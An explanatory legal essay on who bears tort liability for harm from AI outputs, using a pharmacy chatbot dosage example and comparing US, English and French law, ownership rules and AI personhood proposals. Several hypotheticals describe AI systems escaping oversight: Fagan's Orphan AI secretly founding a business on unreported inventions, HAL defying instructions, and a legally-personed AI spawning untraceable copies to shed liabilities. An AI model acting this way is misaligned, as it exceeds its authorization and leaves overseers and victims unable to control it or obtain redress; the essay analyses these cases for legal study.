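# Who Is Liable for Harm from AI Outputs That No One Owns

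## Tort law, and three ways an AI output can lack an owner

The law of liability for AI outputs determines who pays when something an AI system produces or does injures someone. An output may be text, an image, code, a loan decision, or an action the system takes through software tools, such as placing an order. In most cases there is an obvious company or person to sue. But sometimes the harmful words have no human author, and occasionally nobody can find out who set the system running. Under present law, the AI system itself cannot be sued. People sometimes conclude from all this that no one is liable for an output no one owns.

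Whether they are right is mostly a question of tort law. A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which a court can order one person to compensate another, usually with money. The victim brings the case, not the state. Kim (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a “Black Hole” for Human Agency*, describes the role of tort law in any jurisdiction as allocating liability for harm and compensating the injured. A victim can sue someone they have never dealt with, which matters for AI because what a chatbot tells one person often reaches another.

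Suppose a pharmacy puts a chatbot on its website, using a language model that another company trained. A customer asks how much of a medicine her father should take, and the chatbot gives a dose that is too high. She passes the answer on to her father, who takes that dose and falls ill. His losses come to $100,000.

Three parties matter besides the father. The developer is whoever trains an AI model or builds the AI product, in this case the model company. The deployer is the business or public body that puts the system to work in its own service, in this case the pharmacy. The user is the person who prompts the system or acts on its output, in this case the daughter. One firm can fill two of these roles: a pharmacy that writes its own dosage application on top of the model is the developer of that application as well as its deployer. Real supply chains are longer still. The Ada Lovelace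 Institute, a British research body, also counts data providers and hosting companies among the participants, as Whittaker notes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*

### What the father has to prove

His most likely claim is in negligence, which is liability for harm that someone causes by failing to take reasonable care. He must prove five things against each defendant.

1. Duty. The defendant owed him a duty to take reasonable care. A pharmacy owes one to a customer who asks about a dose. The father never typed a word to the chatbot, so his lawyer must argue that the duty extends to the person who was going to swallow the medicine.
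2. Breach. The defendant took less care than a reasonable person in its position would have taken. Putting the chatbot online without checking its dosage answers against a standard reference might qualify.
3. Factual cause. The harm would not have happened but for the breach. If the daughter had already settled on the same wrong dose from memory, the pharmacy's carelessness made no difference.
4. Foreseeable connection. The injury was the kind of injury that made the conduct careless in the first place, and no independent event broke the link. Overdose is a foreseeable result of a wrong dose. A car crash on the way to collect the medicine is not.
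5. Damage. He suffered a loss that the law recognises. A wrong answer that nobody acts on is not negligence, however careless the people behind it were.

Under strict liability, a defendant is liable for harm whether or not they took care. American courts apply it, for example, to a firm that blasts rock with explosives and damages a neighbour's house. Product liability makes those who make or sell a defective product liable for the harm it causes. In its strict forms, the victim must prove the defect but not how it arose. Whether software, or a chatbot's answer, counts as a product is disputed.

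Vicarious liability is liability for another person's tort. If a human pharmacist had carelessly told the daughter the wrong dose, the pharmacy would have to pay as the pharmacist's employer, even if its managers had done nothing wrong.

### Three meanings of "no one owns it"

An AI output can lack an owner because it has no human author and therefore no copyright. In November 2018 Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied to register US copyright in a picture, "A Recent Entrance to Paradise", naming his program, the Creativity Machine, as its sole author and himself as its owner. Bomboy (2026) recounts the case, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*. The Copyright Office refused the application in 2019, a federal district judge upheld the refusal in 2023, and the Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit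 agreed in March 2025. On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined without comment to hear Thaler's appeal, which ended the case but set no precedent of its own.

The appeals court relied on the wording of the Copyright Act. Copyright vests at once in the author as property, which a machine cannot own, and its term depends on the author's lifespan, which a machine lacks, as the National Law Review explains in *Human Authorship Required*. Thaler had waived the argument that building the program made him the author, according to Bloomberg Government's *Denial of Copyright to AI ‘Author’ Affirmed by D.C. Circuit* (2025). Judge Patricia Millett wrote that the law requires only a human author, "the person who created, operated, or used artificial intelligence", which roughly describes the developer, the deployer and the user. The ruling is narrower than its reputation suggests, because the court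 left open whether any of them might be an author in another case.

The Copyright Office had already taken the general position, in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025), that purely AI-generated material gets no copyright and that prompts alone do not give a person enough control over the result, at least with the technology then generally available. A person's own expression stays protected where it remains perceptible in the output, and the Office decides case by case whether the human contribution is enough. A single work can therefore be part owned and part unowned. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, give the example of the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn*. The Office registered its text and the arrangement of its pictures but excluded the pictures themselves, which came from the image generator Midjourney.

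The terms of service for an AI tool may also limit users' ownership of what they make with it, and the provider may change those terms without notice, as *Who is Liable When AI Goes Wrong?* warns in *Communications of the ACM*. These terms can settle whether the company, its customer or both may use a text, but they cannot create a copyright that the statute withholds. A clause giving the customer "ownership" of an unprotected output therefore gives her little that she could enforce against a stranger who copied it. The terms also do not bind the father, who never agreed to them.

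"No one owns it" can also mean that no legal person acted. Legal personality is the capacity to hold rights, owe duties, sue and be sued. Humans and companies have it. *Can AI be sued?*, by the law firm Bristows, explains that AI systems do not have it in English law, so responsibility has to rest with natural or legal persons. American law is similar. Mukherjee and Chang point to the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American case law, which treats agency as a relationship between two persons. The European Parliament suggested a legal status for robots in 2017 but had dropped the idea by 2020. Kim quotes its reason, which was that harm from AI is "nearly always the result of someone building, deploying or interfering with the systems".

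Vicarious liability requires a person who has committed a tort, so it does not apply to the chatbot's own outputs, because the chatbot is not a person. An employer can still be vicariously liable for an employee who uses a chatbot carelessly. Giving the chatbot legal personality probably would not help the father anyway. Any judgment he won against a chatbot with no money would be worthless unless the law also required someone to fund or insure the chatbot.

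Lastly, the phrase can mean that nobody can trace the people behind the system. Somebody trained the model and somebody started the program, which is still running on rented servers, but the victim cannot discover who they were. This is a problem of evidence and enforcement, since someone may well be liable but the victim does not know whom to sue. The father does not have this problem, because he knows which pharmacy it was.

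### From "no owner" to "no one liable"

The argument that an ownerless output leaves no one liable usually goes by too quickly to examine. Written out, it has three premises:

1. The output has no human author.
2. What has no author has no owner.
3. Only the author or owner of a thing is liable for the harm it does.

It would follow that no one is liable for the harm this output did.

The first premise is sometimes true. A dosage answer that a chatbot composed by itself very probably has no author under American law, and conceding this does not weaken the argument.

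The second premise is shakier. Mukherjee and Chang observe that the United Kingdom's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 treats the person who makes the necessary arrangements for a computer-generated work as its author. The same text could therefore have an author there but not in the United States, and it would be very strange if the father's right to compensation depended on that difference. The premise also fails to distinguish the output from the system that produced it. Even if no one owns the sentence that gave the wrong dose, the pharmacy runs the website and the model company controls the model.

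The third premise is false, so the argument fails. If a human pharmacist told the daughter the wrong dose aloud, the pharmacy would be liable even though nobody would own a copyright in the remark. American copyright law protects only works in some fixed form, and a bare dosage would not qualify even in writing. A man who borrows a car and carelessly drives it into a cyclist is also liable, though he owns no part of the car. Nor does owning a copyright by itself make someone liable. If a stranger drops a framed print of a photograph on someone's foot, the photographer who holds the copyright owes the injured person nothing.

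These cases reflect the different purposes of copyright and tort law. Congress grants copyright to encourage people to create, under a constitutional power to "promote the Progress of Science and useful Arts". A judge in a tort case asks who caused a harm or who controlled the risk of it. French law calls that control custody (*garde*), meaning the use, control and direction of a thing, regardless of who holds title to it. The five elements of negligence do not include authorship or ownership.

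It helps that liability does not depend on authorship, because otherwise a company could avoid liability by taking people out of the process. A pharmacy whose staff edited every chatbot answer might count as an author and have to pay for any harm, while one that let the chatbot run unsupervised would pay nothing.

### The responsibility gap

Repairing the third premise makes the argument much harder to answer. In the repaired argument, people should answer for what a machine does only if they could control it or could have foreseen it, and with some machines nobody could do either. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued along these lines about machines that learn. The manufacturer cannot foresee everything such a machine will do, and the operator cannot control it from moment to moment. Blaming either looks unfair, and there is no one else to blame.

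Matthias was concerned with both moral and legal responsibility. Tort liability does not always require moral responsibility, as strict liability shows. But a negligence claim depends on foreseeability, so the responsibility gap he described also applies to the father's main claim.

Mukherjee and Chang argue that when an AI system does harm, tort law relies on the user's control over the output and the developer's ability to foresee how people will use the system and what may go wrong. Either is enough for a court to hold someone liable. For example, a person who drafts a contract with ChatGPT directs the work and is responsible for the errors in it, and the manufacturer of a narrow diagnostic tool can foresee how doctors will use it. Newer systems, which plan and carry out many steps towards a goal that a human sets, weaken both the user's control and the developer's foresight.

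Mukherjee and Chang call this fluid agency. The system's behaviour is stochastic, because chance enters at each step and small differences compound. It is dynamic, because each response depends on the conversation so far. It is also adaptive, because the system picks up a user's preferences without explicit instruction, while the user's own thinking shifts in response. After a long exchange, nobody can reliably tell which parts of the result came from the human and which from the machine. Mukherjee and Chang call this unmappability, and they deny that better record-keeping would solve it, since a log records inputs and outputs but not where an idea came from.

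Mukherjee and Chang see three kinds of failure in tort law as a result. The first is Matthias's gap. The second is what the researcher Madeleine Elish named the moral crumple zone, where blame falls on the nearest person even though that person had little control. Their example is the driver of a Tesla on Autopilot who pleaded no contest to vehicular manslaughter after a fatal crash in California. They call the third the enterprise responsibility gap. For example, a company uses an AI agent to screen job applicants, and the agent gradually begins to discriminate without any employee intending or noticing it. The company keeps the benefit of the agent but escapes liability for the harm. This example is weaker than it looks because, as Mukherjee and Chang acknowledge, American anti-discrimination law already makes employers liable for screening tools with a discriminatory effect, even when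 an outside vendor built the tool.

They propose a principle of functional equivalence. If the origin of an output remains uncertain despite reasonable record-keeping, the law should stop trying to determine it and treat the human and machine contributions as equivalent when assigning rights and responsibility. They insist that this does not make people and machines morally equal. In tort, the principle would mean strict liability for developers in high-impact or safety-critical fields, and wider liability for organisations that deploy AI. A safe harbour would reduce liability for those who could show good practice in risk assessment, testing, monitoring and oversight. For common, less serious harms, they suggest no-fault compensation schemes modelled on the American fund for vaccine injuries, which would pay victims without requiring them to sort out the causes.

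The argument from entanglement is stronger in copyright than in tort. Officials registering a copyright must separate the human's expression from the machine's, and they cannot proceed if nobody can tell the two apart. The father's lawyer needs to show only that someone acted carelessly and that the careless act led to the injury. The wrong figure may have come from the daughter's odd phrasing or from a chance step inside the model, but in either case someone at the pharmacy separately decided to offer dosage answers without checking them. Entanglement does make causation harder to prove. The same question can produce a different answer the next time, so the lawyer may struggle to show that reasonable testing would have caught this error.

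Kim rejects the idea of a gap on related grounds, arguing that humans still control AI but that this control is spread among the many people who choose the data, design the training and decide where to use the result. Kim relies partly on the claim that machine-learning systems are deterministic and give the same output whenever all the conditions are the same. That claim adds little support, because a deterministic system can still surprise everyone who built it, but the argument about dispersed control does not depend on it. Having many contributors makes the responsible person harder to find, but it does not mean that no one is responsible.

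### The English answer

The most detailed official-sounding response to this gap comes from England. On 7 July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published its Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms. The Ministry of Justice supports the Taskforce, and Sir Geoffrey Vos, the Master of the Rolls and senior civil judge of England and Wales, chairs it. Six lawyers drafted the statement (Fountain Court Chambers, *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms*, 2026). The statement covers unintended harm but excludes intellectual property, data protection and public authorities' use of AI.

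The Statement does not bind any court, and Mills & Reeve point out in *UKJT issues final legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) that the Taskforce says it is not legal advice. English judges have followed the Taskforce's earlier statements on cryptocurrency, so this one will probably carry weight. But Whittaker, who belonged to the expert group behind it, concedes that very few AI liability cases have reached the courts, so the Statement is a forecast by well-placed lawyers. The Taskforce also has the job of promoting English law, and Vos (2026) argued in his *John Lehane Memorial Lecture* that commercial parties will choose legal systems that offer clarity about AI. A finding that English law can already deal with AI harm helps to promote it, which is a reason to examine the arguments as well as the standing of the lawyers who made them.

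The Taskforce's central conclusion is that English law can generally deal with harm from AI without a wholly new regime. It reaches this conclusion even though it defines AI as autonomous technology and identifies three troublesome features: an unpredictable relation between input and output, opaque reasoning, and limited control by the user, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). Mukherjee and Chang start from much the same features but disagree with the Taskforce about what follows from them.

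The Taskforce expects contract to settle most disputes between companies in the supply chain, and negligence to settle most of the rest. Careless users and the developers of narrow applications are the most likely defendants. Developers of general-purpose models face less risk of liability when others use those models in unforeseeable or poorly tested ways. The Taskforce takes almost the opposite view to Matthias on autonomous acts. It thinks a developer or deployer is highly likely to be liable for them "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable", as quoted in Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026).

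Much depends on how courts read the words "of the kind". Anybody at the pharmacy could have foreseen that a chatbot would sometimes state a wrong dose, even if nobody foresaw this wrong dose for this medicine. If courts describe the risk that generally, few chatbot errors will count as unforeseeable, and Matthias's gap will cover only strange cases, not a wrong dose from a pharmacy chatbot. Strange cases may become more common as systems take on longer and more varied tasks.

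The Taskforce accepts that opacity can make causation difficult to prove, but denies that the difficulty is worse than in other fields. According to Mills & Reeve, one answer it offers is that experts can vary the prompts and observe what the system does. This partly answers Mukherjee and Chang, since an expert who reruns the daughter's question many times can estimate how often the error appears without knowing where any single answer came from. The method works only if someone has kept the conversation and the same version of the model is still available.

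The Taskforce's confidence reaches its limit when the pharmacy has been careful. If the pharmacy chose a suitable model, tested the dosage answers properly and monitored them, but the wrong answer still slipped through, there is no breach and an ordinary negligence claim fails. Strict liability under the Consumer Protection Act 1987 is unlikely to help, because the Taskforce reads that Act as covering AI in physical products and not software alone. Unless the pharmacy owed a duty that it could not delegate, the father bears the whole $100,000 loss. Under Mukherjee and Chang's scheme, the pharmacy could owe him compensation even if it was not careless. But their safe harbour would reduce the liability of careful firms like this one, so he would still bear part of the loss unless a no-fault fund made up the difference.

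## Harm from ownerless things and from AI systems that cannot be traced

The father in the pharmacy case knows whom to sue. Suppose instead that he read the wrong dose in a health newsletter that a program writes, emails to subscribers and funds from their fees. In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, the law professor Frank Fagan (2026) uses an automated newsletter to show how a program could keep doing business after every record of its owner had disappeared. If nobody can identify the newsletter's developer, deployer or user, it is an untraceable system, and the father has no one to sue for negligence.

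Long before software existed, courts dealt with harm from stray animals, snow, rubbish and old explosives that had no obvious owner. Liability usually fell on the last owner, whoever controlled the thing, or the owner of the land where it lay.

### Custody in French law

French law has the broadest rule. Article 1242 of the Civil Code makes a person liable for damage caused by "things in one's custody", as translated in Petroff Law Firm's *Article 1242 of the French Civil Code*. *Custodian's Liability* (Wagner, 2012) says the drafters meant this phrase only to introduce the articles on animals and buildings that follow it. France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, turned it into an independent rule. In 1896 it used the phrase to hold an employer liable when a towboat's boiler exploded and killed a worker, although nobody could show that the employer was at fault. At that stage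 the court only presumed fault, and a defendant could still avoid liability by disproving it. In 1930, in a case about a truck that seriously injured a pedestrian, the court removed that defence.

A thing's custodian is whoever has the use, direction and control of it, and even an infant can qualify. The custodian can be liable even if the thing is not dangerous or defective. Proof of reasonable care is not a defence, but an outside event that was both unforeseeable and unavoidable is. The victim's carelessness usually reduces the award. English and German law have no such rule, and Wagner calls it an idiosyncrasy of French law.

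Custody and ownership usually go together, so French courts presume that the owner is the custodian. The owner can rebut the presumption by proving that custody passed to someone else. In the leading case, *Franck* (1941), a thief stole Dr Franck's car and ran a man over. The court held that Franck was not liable because the theft had left him unable to watch over the car.

The rule for animals is different. Under article 1243, an animal's owner, or the person using it, is liable "whether the animal was in his custody or whether it was lost or escaped" (Petroff Law Firm's *Article 1243 of the French Civil Code*). If Franck's horse had escaped and trampled the same man, Franck would have had to pay. Either rule could plausibly apply to an AI system that its operator has lost track of.

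### What the courts do with the test

The choice between the two may matter less than it appears. Denizot (2026), in *La responsabilidad del propietario por el hecho de sus cosas*, argues that French judges recite the *Franck* test and then hold the owner liable anyway. In a 2020 case, an eleven-year-old boy visiting friends with his mother found a pellet pistol in their basement and hurt himself with it. The boy was plainly using and controlling the pistol, while its owner was upstairs and knew nothing about it, yet the court held that custody had never left the owner. The boy's age cannot explain the ruling, since French law has accepted very young children as custodians since 1984, and courts have also refused to find that custody passed to adults. In a 2002 case, a man bought a ladder for a woman, took it to her home to hang her curtains and fell off it. The court held that she was the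 ladder's custodian, though she had never touched it.

Custody sometimes passes to another person, usually under a contract such as a lease. But a farmer who pays to graze his cows in someone else's field remains their custodian. Courts are more willing to find that custody has passed to a professional, such as a jockey who trains a horse. Denizot objects to this because it reintroduces fault by assuming that an expert should have kept the thing under control.

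She concludes that French courts do the opposite of what they say. She criticises their reasoning more than their results, which she defends by citing the jurist Jean-Émile Labbé. He wrote in 1890 that anyone who introduces a source of accidents into the world for their own benefit does so at their own risk. Her examples show a tendency but not how common it is, and she cites some decisions that went the other way. If she is right about the tendency, though, an AI operator in France could not count on avoiding liability by showing that it had lost control of the system.

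### Things that nobody owns

Denizot also collects cases in which landowners paid for harm caused by things they had never owned. In 2023 the Cour de cassation heard a case about a company that had held a reception at a snow-covered site. A man ignored the path the company had cleared, took an uncleared one, fell and became paraplegic. Nobody owned the snow, but the court held the company liable by attributing the accident to the path, which was slippery and which the company had not closed. Denizot would prefer the court to say openly that a landowner is liable for harm from an ownerless thing once it has settled on the land. Some scholars reach the same result by saying that the landowner controls settled snow, but she points out that snow can fall overnight or turn to ice before anyone can act.

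In another of her examples, landowners may have to pay for the harm wild rabbits do, even though nobody owns the rabbits. Pond owners can be liable for the noise of frogs under the separate law of nuisance. They may also commit an offence if they fill in the pond, because French law protects some species of frog.

Waste once belonged to somebody, and Denizot finds an order of liability for it. The former owner pays if anyone can identify them; otherwise, the owner of the land where the waste lies pays. The owner of a field is therefore liable for mud that vehicles carry from it onto the road, and the owner of dunes is liable for sand that the wind blows away.

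A Belgian case from 1988 shows what happens when the former owner is unknown. A woman slipped on an ice cream that somebody had dropped in a shopping centre. The Belgian Cour de cassation held the centre liable, reasoning that the ice cream had become part of the floor. As Denizot remarks, this is false, but without the fiction the woman would have received nothing. Wagner's account suggests why the judges needed it. Belgian law adopted the French rule but limited it to defective things. The ice cream alone was not a defective thing, but treating it as part of the floor made the floor defective.

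The case closest to an abandoned AI system involves a detonator. In the 1930s a man used detonators to quarry building stone, and his daughter later inherited his house. A workman there threw broken tiles onto rubble from a demolished wall, and a detonator in the rubble exploded and injured him. The daughter denied being its custodian, but in 2003 the Cour de cassation held that she was, because the detonator was on her property, "whatever its origin". Denizot groups this with the cases that trace waste back to a former owner, but the court's wording fits the landowner rule better. Under that wording, the daughter would have been liable even if a stranger had left the detonator there.

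The order of liability is not fully settled. Older decisions on snow required proof that the landowner was at fault, and French environmental law holds a landowner liable for other people's waste only if the landowner was negligent. Denizot reports that scholars have sharply criticised the courts as unpredictable.

Giving a thing up rarely ends liability for it. An owner who abandons something still owes compensation for harm it has already done. French law lets people abandon land only if it is wasteland, heath or ground that often floods, and the land then passes to the municipality. It forbids abandoning animals, and it allows people to leave rubbish only in authorised places and on the authority's conditions. Even an owner who hands waste to a disposal firm stays liable, alongside the firm, for damage the waste causes. Some French scholars now write of a "duty of ownership". But according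 to Denizot, illegal dumping has soared as the conditions for lawful disposal have become stricter.

### Wild animals and other people's hazards in the common law

English and American law have no general rule of custody, but their rules on dangerous animals come close to one. Under California's standard jury instruction, people who "own, keep, or control wild animals" are responsible for the harm the animals do, however carefully they guard them (Justia's *CACI No. 461. Strict Liability for Injury Caused by Wild Animal* (2003)). vLex's *Section 12.54 Strict Liability* (2016) quotes a Missouri decision of 1857, *Canefox v. Crenshaw*, which borrowed the English judge Matthew Hale's rule that an owner must pay if the animals escape and hurt someone, even if the owner took every care to keep them in.

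In England and Wales, the Animals Act 1971 replaced the judge-made rules. The keeper of an animal from a dangerous species is strictly liable for the damage it does. A species is dangerous if people in the British Islands do not commonly domesticate it and its adults are likely to cause severe damage unless restrained. For any other animal, the keeper is liable only if the damage was likely, or likely to be severe, because the animal had an unusual characteristic that the keeper knew about.

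A keeper is someone who owns or possesses the animal. If an animal no longer has an owner or possessor, the last keeper "continues to be a keeper of the animal until another person becomes a keeper". A man who opens his tiger's cage, gives up all claim to it and moves abroad is therefore still liable for what it does next. The Dangerous Wild Animals Act 1976, which requires owners of such animals to hold a licence, uses almost the same wording.

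Liability can outlast ownership in the United States too. After monkeys escaped from a South Carolina laboratory in 2024, the law professors Angela Fernandez and Justin Marceau wrote a commentary on who owned them (summarised by the University of Toronto, 2024). The captor of a wild animal generally stays liable for the damage it does after escaping, but the animal may no longer belong to anyone, especially if it joins an existing wild population.

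Strict liability for animals covers only harm from the traits that make the species dangerous, a limit Maine's highest court discussed in *Byram v. Main*. If an escaped bear falls asleep on a highway and a driver crashes into it, the driver has to prove negligence, because the bear was merely in the wrong place.

Landowners are much better protected from liability under the common law than in France. In *Williams v. Gibbs*, quoted by FindLaw, the Georgia Court of Appeals held that landowners need not guard visitors against wild animals they neither own nor keep. Landowners are not necessarily the keepers even of tame animals that live on their land. DWF's *Bull v Helps and Helps* (2024) describes a case in which a woman kept two horses in the defendants' paddock, and one kicked her in the face after the defendants had driven a small tractor through a corner of the field. A court struck out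 her Animals Act claim at first instance because the defendants were not the horse's keepers.

English law is stricter with landowners who know about a danger. In *Sedleigh-Denfield v O'Callaghan* (1940), a local council had laid a drainage pipe on a religious order's land without permission and had put its grating in the wrong place. The pipe blocked and flooded a neighbour's garden. The House of Lords held the order liable for a hazard that trespassers had created, because the order knew or should have known about the pipe and had done nothing to make it safe.

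### Who would answer for an untraceable system

Nobody designed these rules for software, and every case so far concerned a physical thing. A court might refuse to extend them to a program. If it did extend them, the father could try suing the person who started the newsletter, the company whose server it runs on, or anyone who holds its passwords.

The original operator, who started the system, is legally the strongest candidate for liability. Under the English rule for animals, operators stay liable until someone else takes over, and under the French rule they stay liable after an escape. *Franck* would probably not release the operator from liability. The thief who stole Franck's car became its custodian in his place, but no one has taken over a newsletter that its operator forgot. These rules don't help the father while he cannot find the operator, but they would if a payment record or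 an old email later identified them.

Whoever holds the passwords best fits the French definition of a custodian, because they can change what the newsletter prints, take its income or shut it down. If they stole the passwords and locked the operator out, the case is like *Franck*. But someone whose password is stolen usually still has it, unlike someone whose car is stolen. If the operator can still log in, they have not lost control, and a court might find that both the operator and the thief have custody. If nobody has the passwords, because the operator lost them or the program generated its own, then no one has use, direction and control, and the company that owns the server is the only defendant left.

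That company, the host, can close the account or switch off the machine. It does not choose what the newsletter prints, and it may be unable to read the program if the operator encrypted it. It has some control but neither use nor direction, so the words of the French test do not fit it well. The results of the French cases fit it much better, because the company with the snowy path and the woman with the detonator were both liable, and they had no more power over the thing than a host has over a customer's program. If a court followed Denizot's order for waste, the host would be liable because no one can identify the operator.

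The host has a good defense under European Union law, though. The Digital Services Act shields hosts from liability for illegal content that they store for customers and do not know about. It is uncertain whether that protection would cover harm done by a running program.

In England or Georgia, the host would resemble the owners of the paddock, and the father would probably lose. He would have a stronger case if someone had warned the host about the wrong doses and the host had left the newsletter running, because the host would then be more like the religious order that ignored the pipe.

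Applying the animal rules to an AI system also requires deciding which species it resembles. A program built to break into computers is like a tiger, since anyone would expect it to cause severe damage. A health newsletter is more like a dog, so under the English rule for dogs, the father would have to show that the keeper knew this newsletter tended to get doses wrong. That is hard to show when he cannot find the keeper.

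### Fagan's ownership rules

Fagan approaches the problem from the other end. He asks who should own an untraceable system, on the assumption that an owner will look after it, pay tax on its earnings and answer for the harm it does. He describes three ways in which a system can become untraceable:

- Its owner loses track of it, as someone might lose a pet that has no tag.
- Another AI system creates it and leaves nothing in it that points back to the parent system.
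- Its creator builds it to be untraceable, for example by having it pay its own bills from an anonymous cryptocurrency address.

The economist Tyler Cowen worries that people will avoid tax by renouncing ownership of an AI system while continuing to use its services. He also suggests that nobody owns a system that another system created without instructions. Fagan disagrees, at least when the system that created it is known. He relies on accession, the rule that gives a new thing to the owner of whatever it is most closely connected to. For example, the owner of a cow owns its calf, and the owner of a sum of money owns the interest on it.

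Fagan imagines a company, Parent, Inc., that builds a program called Orphan AI to find gaps between existing patents, and tells it to make a profit. Without Parent's knowledge, Orphan AI sets up a business and sells diagnostic software based on inventions it has not reported. Current law would not allow a company with no human behind it, but Fagan assumes for the sake of argument that it would. He would give the business to Parent because Parent made the more fundamental contribution by building Orphan AI, and because Parent would invest less in such programs if it could not keep what they earned. He adds that a court could hold Parent strictly liable for what Orphan AI does, even if Parent could not have foreseen it.

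Strict liability of this kind would address a problem raised in *Machines Without Principals* (2014), which argues that HAL, the murderous computer in the film *2001*, may no longer have been anyone's agent by the time it defied its instructions. If liability depends on agency, nobody may be liable for a system's worst behaviour. Accession avoids this problem because it makes the farmer the owner of a cow's calf regardless of how the calf behaves.

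When nobody can find the parent, Fagan's answer depends on where the program is. If it is on a private server that only one firm uses, he would again apply accession and give it to that firm. In his example, an employee builds an AI system on a start-up's server and leaves, and the system later creates another there. Since no outsider could reach the server, the new system almost certainly came from inside the firm.

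If the program is running in the cloud, Fagan would give it to the first person to capture it. This rule, called first possession, traditionally applies to wild animals. He sees no reason to give the program to Amazon merely because it is on Amazon's servers, since Amazon did nothing to attract it, does not control it and has no more incentive than anyone else to improve it. Capture would mean gaining decrypted access, which is easy to verify. American law makes it a crime to break into an account this way, so Congress would have to create an exception. People who tried to capture the program and failed would have wasted their effort, but Fagan thinks the rule is worthwhile as long as the benefit of bringing the program under someone's control outweighs that waste.

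Some systems will cost more to capture than they are worth, and some will be malicious. Fagan suggests that governments or charities pay a bounty to whoever first captures or destroys such a system. He argues that declaring the government the owner would achieve nothing, because someone would still have to catch the system, and the declaration would discourage everyone else from trying. He would make the owner of a private server responsible for a malicious system running on it, because the owner can switch the server off. He would make a cloud host responsible only if it could easily isolate or delete the system.

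Fagan's argument for releasing the original owner from liability is weaker than his other arguments. He claims that accidental losses do not discourage people from building AI systems, because people do not expect accidents. Someone who saw a 10% chance of losing a system worth $100 would value it at $90 and refuse to spend $91 on building it, but someone who never considered the possibility would build it. This may be true of a hobbyist with one program. But a company that runs thousands of agents will know roughly how many it loses each year, and it will spend less on tracking them if the losses cost it nothing.

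Treating software as a wild animal is also difficult because software can be copied. Catching an elk removes the danger because the elk is in only one place, but a program may exist in fifty copies, and capturing one leaves the other forty-nine running. Offering a bounty could also lead someone to release a system in order to be paid for catching it.

The father fell ill before anyone captured the newsletter, so its capture helps him only if captors take on liability for earlier harm. Under that rule, no one will want to capture a system that has already done a lot of harm.

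### Would anyone take possession?

This is one form of a general objection to rules based on possession. If possessing a dangerous thing makes people liable for it, sensible people will avoid taking possession of it, and it will remain uncontrolled for longer.

Under the Animals Act, someone who takes an animal into their possession to stop it causing damage, or to return it to its owner, does not become its keeper "by virtue only of that possession". The previous keeper stays liable in the meantime. If courts applied the same rule to software, a security researcher could isolate a harmful program without becoming liable as its keeper. A person who took control of the newsletter and kept it running for the subscription fees would not have this protection.

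The Act goes further for stray horses in England. The occupier of land may detain a horse that is there without permission, but must tell the police within 24 hours. The owner has 96 hours from the start of the detention, excluding weekends and public holidays, to claim the horse and pay for the damage and the cost of keeping it. If the owner does not, ownership passes to the occupier, who may sell the horse or have it destroyed. Since an owner is also a keeper, the occupier becomes liable for the horse when they gain the right to dispose of it. A similar procedure for AI systems would give the original operator a last chance to come forward and set a clear date on which whoever detained the system becomes responsible for it.

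The objection is harder to answer when it concerns hosts. If a host is liable only for systems it knows about, it has a reason not to look. Holding it liable for what it should have known, as in the drainage pipe case, reduces this incentive without removing it. The French approach to snow would remove it, since ignorance would no longer help the host. Hosts would probably respond by demanding proof of identity or a deposit from each customer. That would make untraceable systems rarer, but it would also burden many customers who have done nothing wrong.

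The problem is harder still with original operators, because they already possess the system but can avoid being found. If the law never lets them give up responsibility, some will hide their connection to the system, which is the last of Fagan's three routes. The illegal dumping that Denizot describes suggests this is a real risk. A rule that makes operators liable indefinitely probably needs to be paired with a record of who they are from the day they start the system and a cheap, lawful way to shut it down.

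### Making the system itself pay

If no person can be found to sue, the AI system cannot be the defendant instead, because today it has no legal personality. A legislature could grant it legal personality and require it to hold its own money.

In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, defend a version of this idea. They imagine an AI system that earns enough to pay for its own servers, outlives its owner and years later does some harm. They treat legal personality as a bundle of rights and duties that lawmakers can separate, so a system could be sued without having a vote or being conscious. They draw on maritime law, which lets a claimant sue the ship itself because shipowners are often abroad or hidden behind shell companies. If the owner does not appear, the court can sell the ship to pay the claim. Similarly,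 a court could seize an AI system's funds or order a halt to its software. Hadfield and Koh, quoted in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026), also suggest that AI agents could "sue and be sued in their own 'name' in court".

Leibo and colleagues look to the *peculium* as a model for funding judgments. This was a fund that a Roman slave owner could give a slave to trade with, and creditors could claim only what was in it. The modern equivalent would be an escrow account or insurance policy that a system must have before it can operate. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) considers the law of slavery a poor argument for creating a new legal person. It accepts that lawmakers could create corporate structures for AI systems, but argues that any limit on liability should be transparent. The *peculium* protected the slave owner as well as the creditors, and an AI version could likewise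 protect a known and wealthy company by capping what its victims can recover.

Ships may not support the argument for personality anyway. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, note that American courts have heard cases against 422 casks of wine without treating the casks as persons. Such a case lets a court decide who gets the property when its owner is absent or unknown. They conclude that the law can keep treating the AI systems of 2025 as objects, though they think some far more human-like systems might one day need recognition as persons. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) gives further examples of defendants that are not legal persons. A bankruptcy estate in the United States has its own assets and can be sued, and an ordinary partnership in England can be sued under its firm's name. If the father could find the newsletter's bank account,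 a legislature could let him claim against the account without deciding whether the newsletter is a person.

A simpler solution would be to require every AI system to have a human or corporate sponsor. Leibo and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, because sponsors die and some people will hide their control behind anonymous companies. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that nobody could register an agent without a clear owner, and that every agent would need a credential that expires. If an agent's owner vanished, the agent would lose its authority when the credential ran out, and every service in the scheme would then refuse to deal with it. This would eventually stop the newsletter, but it would not compensate for the harm already done. The proposal also leaves open whether such an agent should ever become a legal person.

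Fagan responds to the case for legal personality by arguing that it would not solve the problem of tracing. Like a dishonest human owner, an AI system with legal personality could create copies that nobody can connect to it, let them do the risky work and have them secretly send back their earnings, leaving the copies with the liabilities. He concludes that the law should look for a traceable owner instead.

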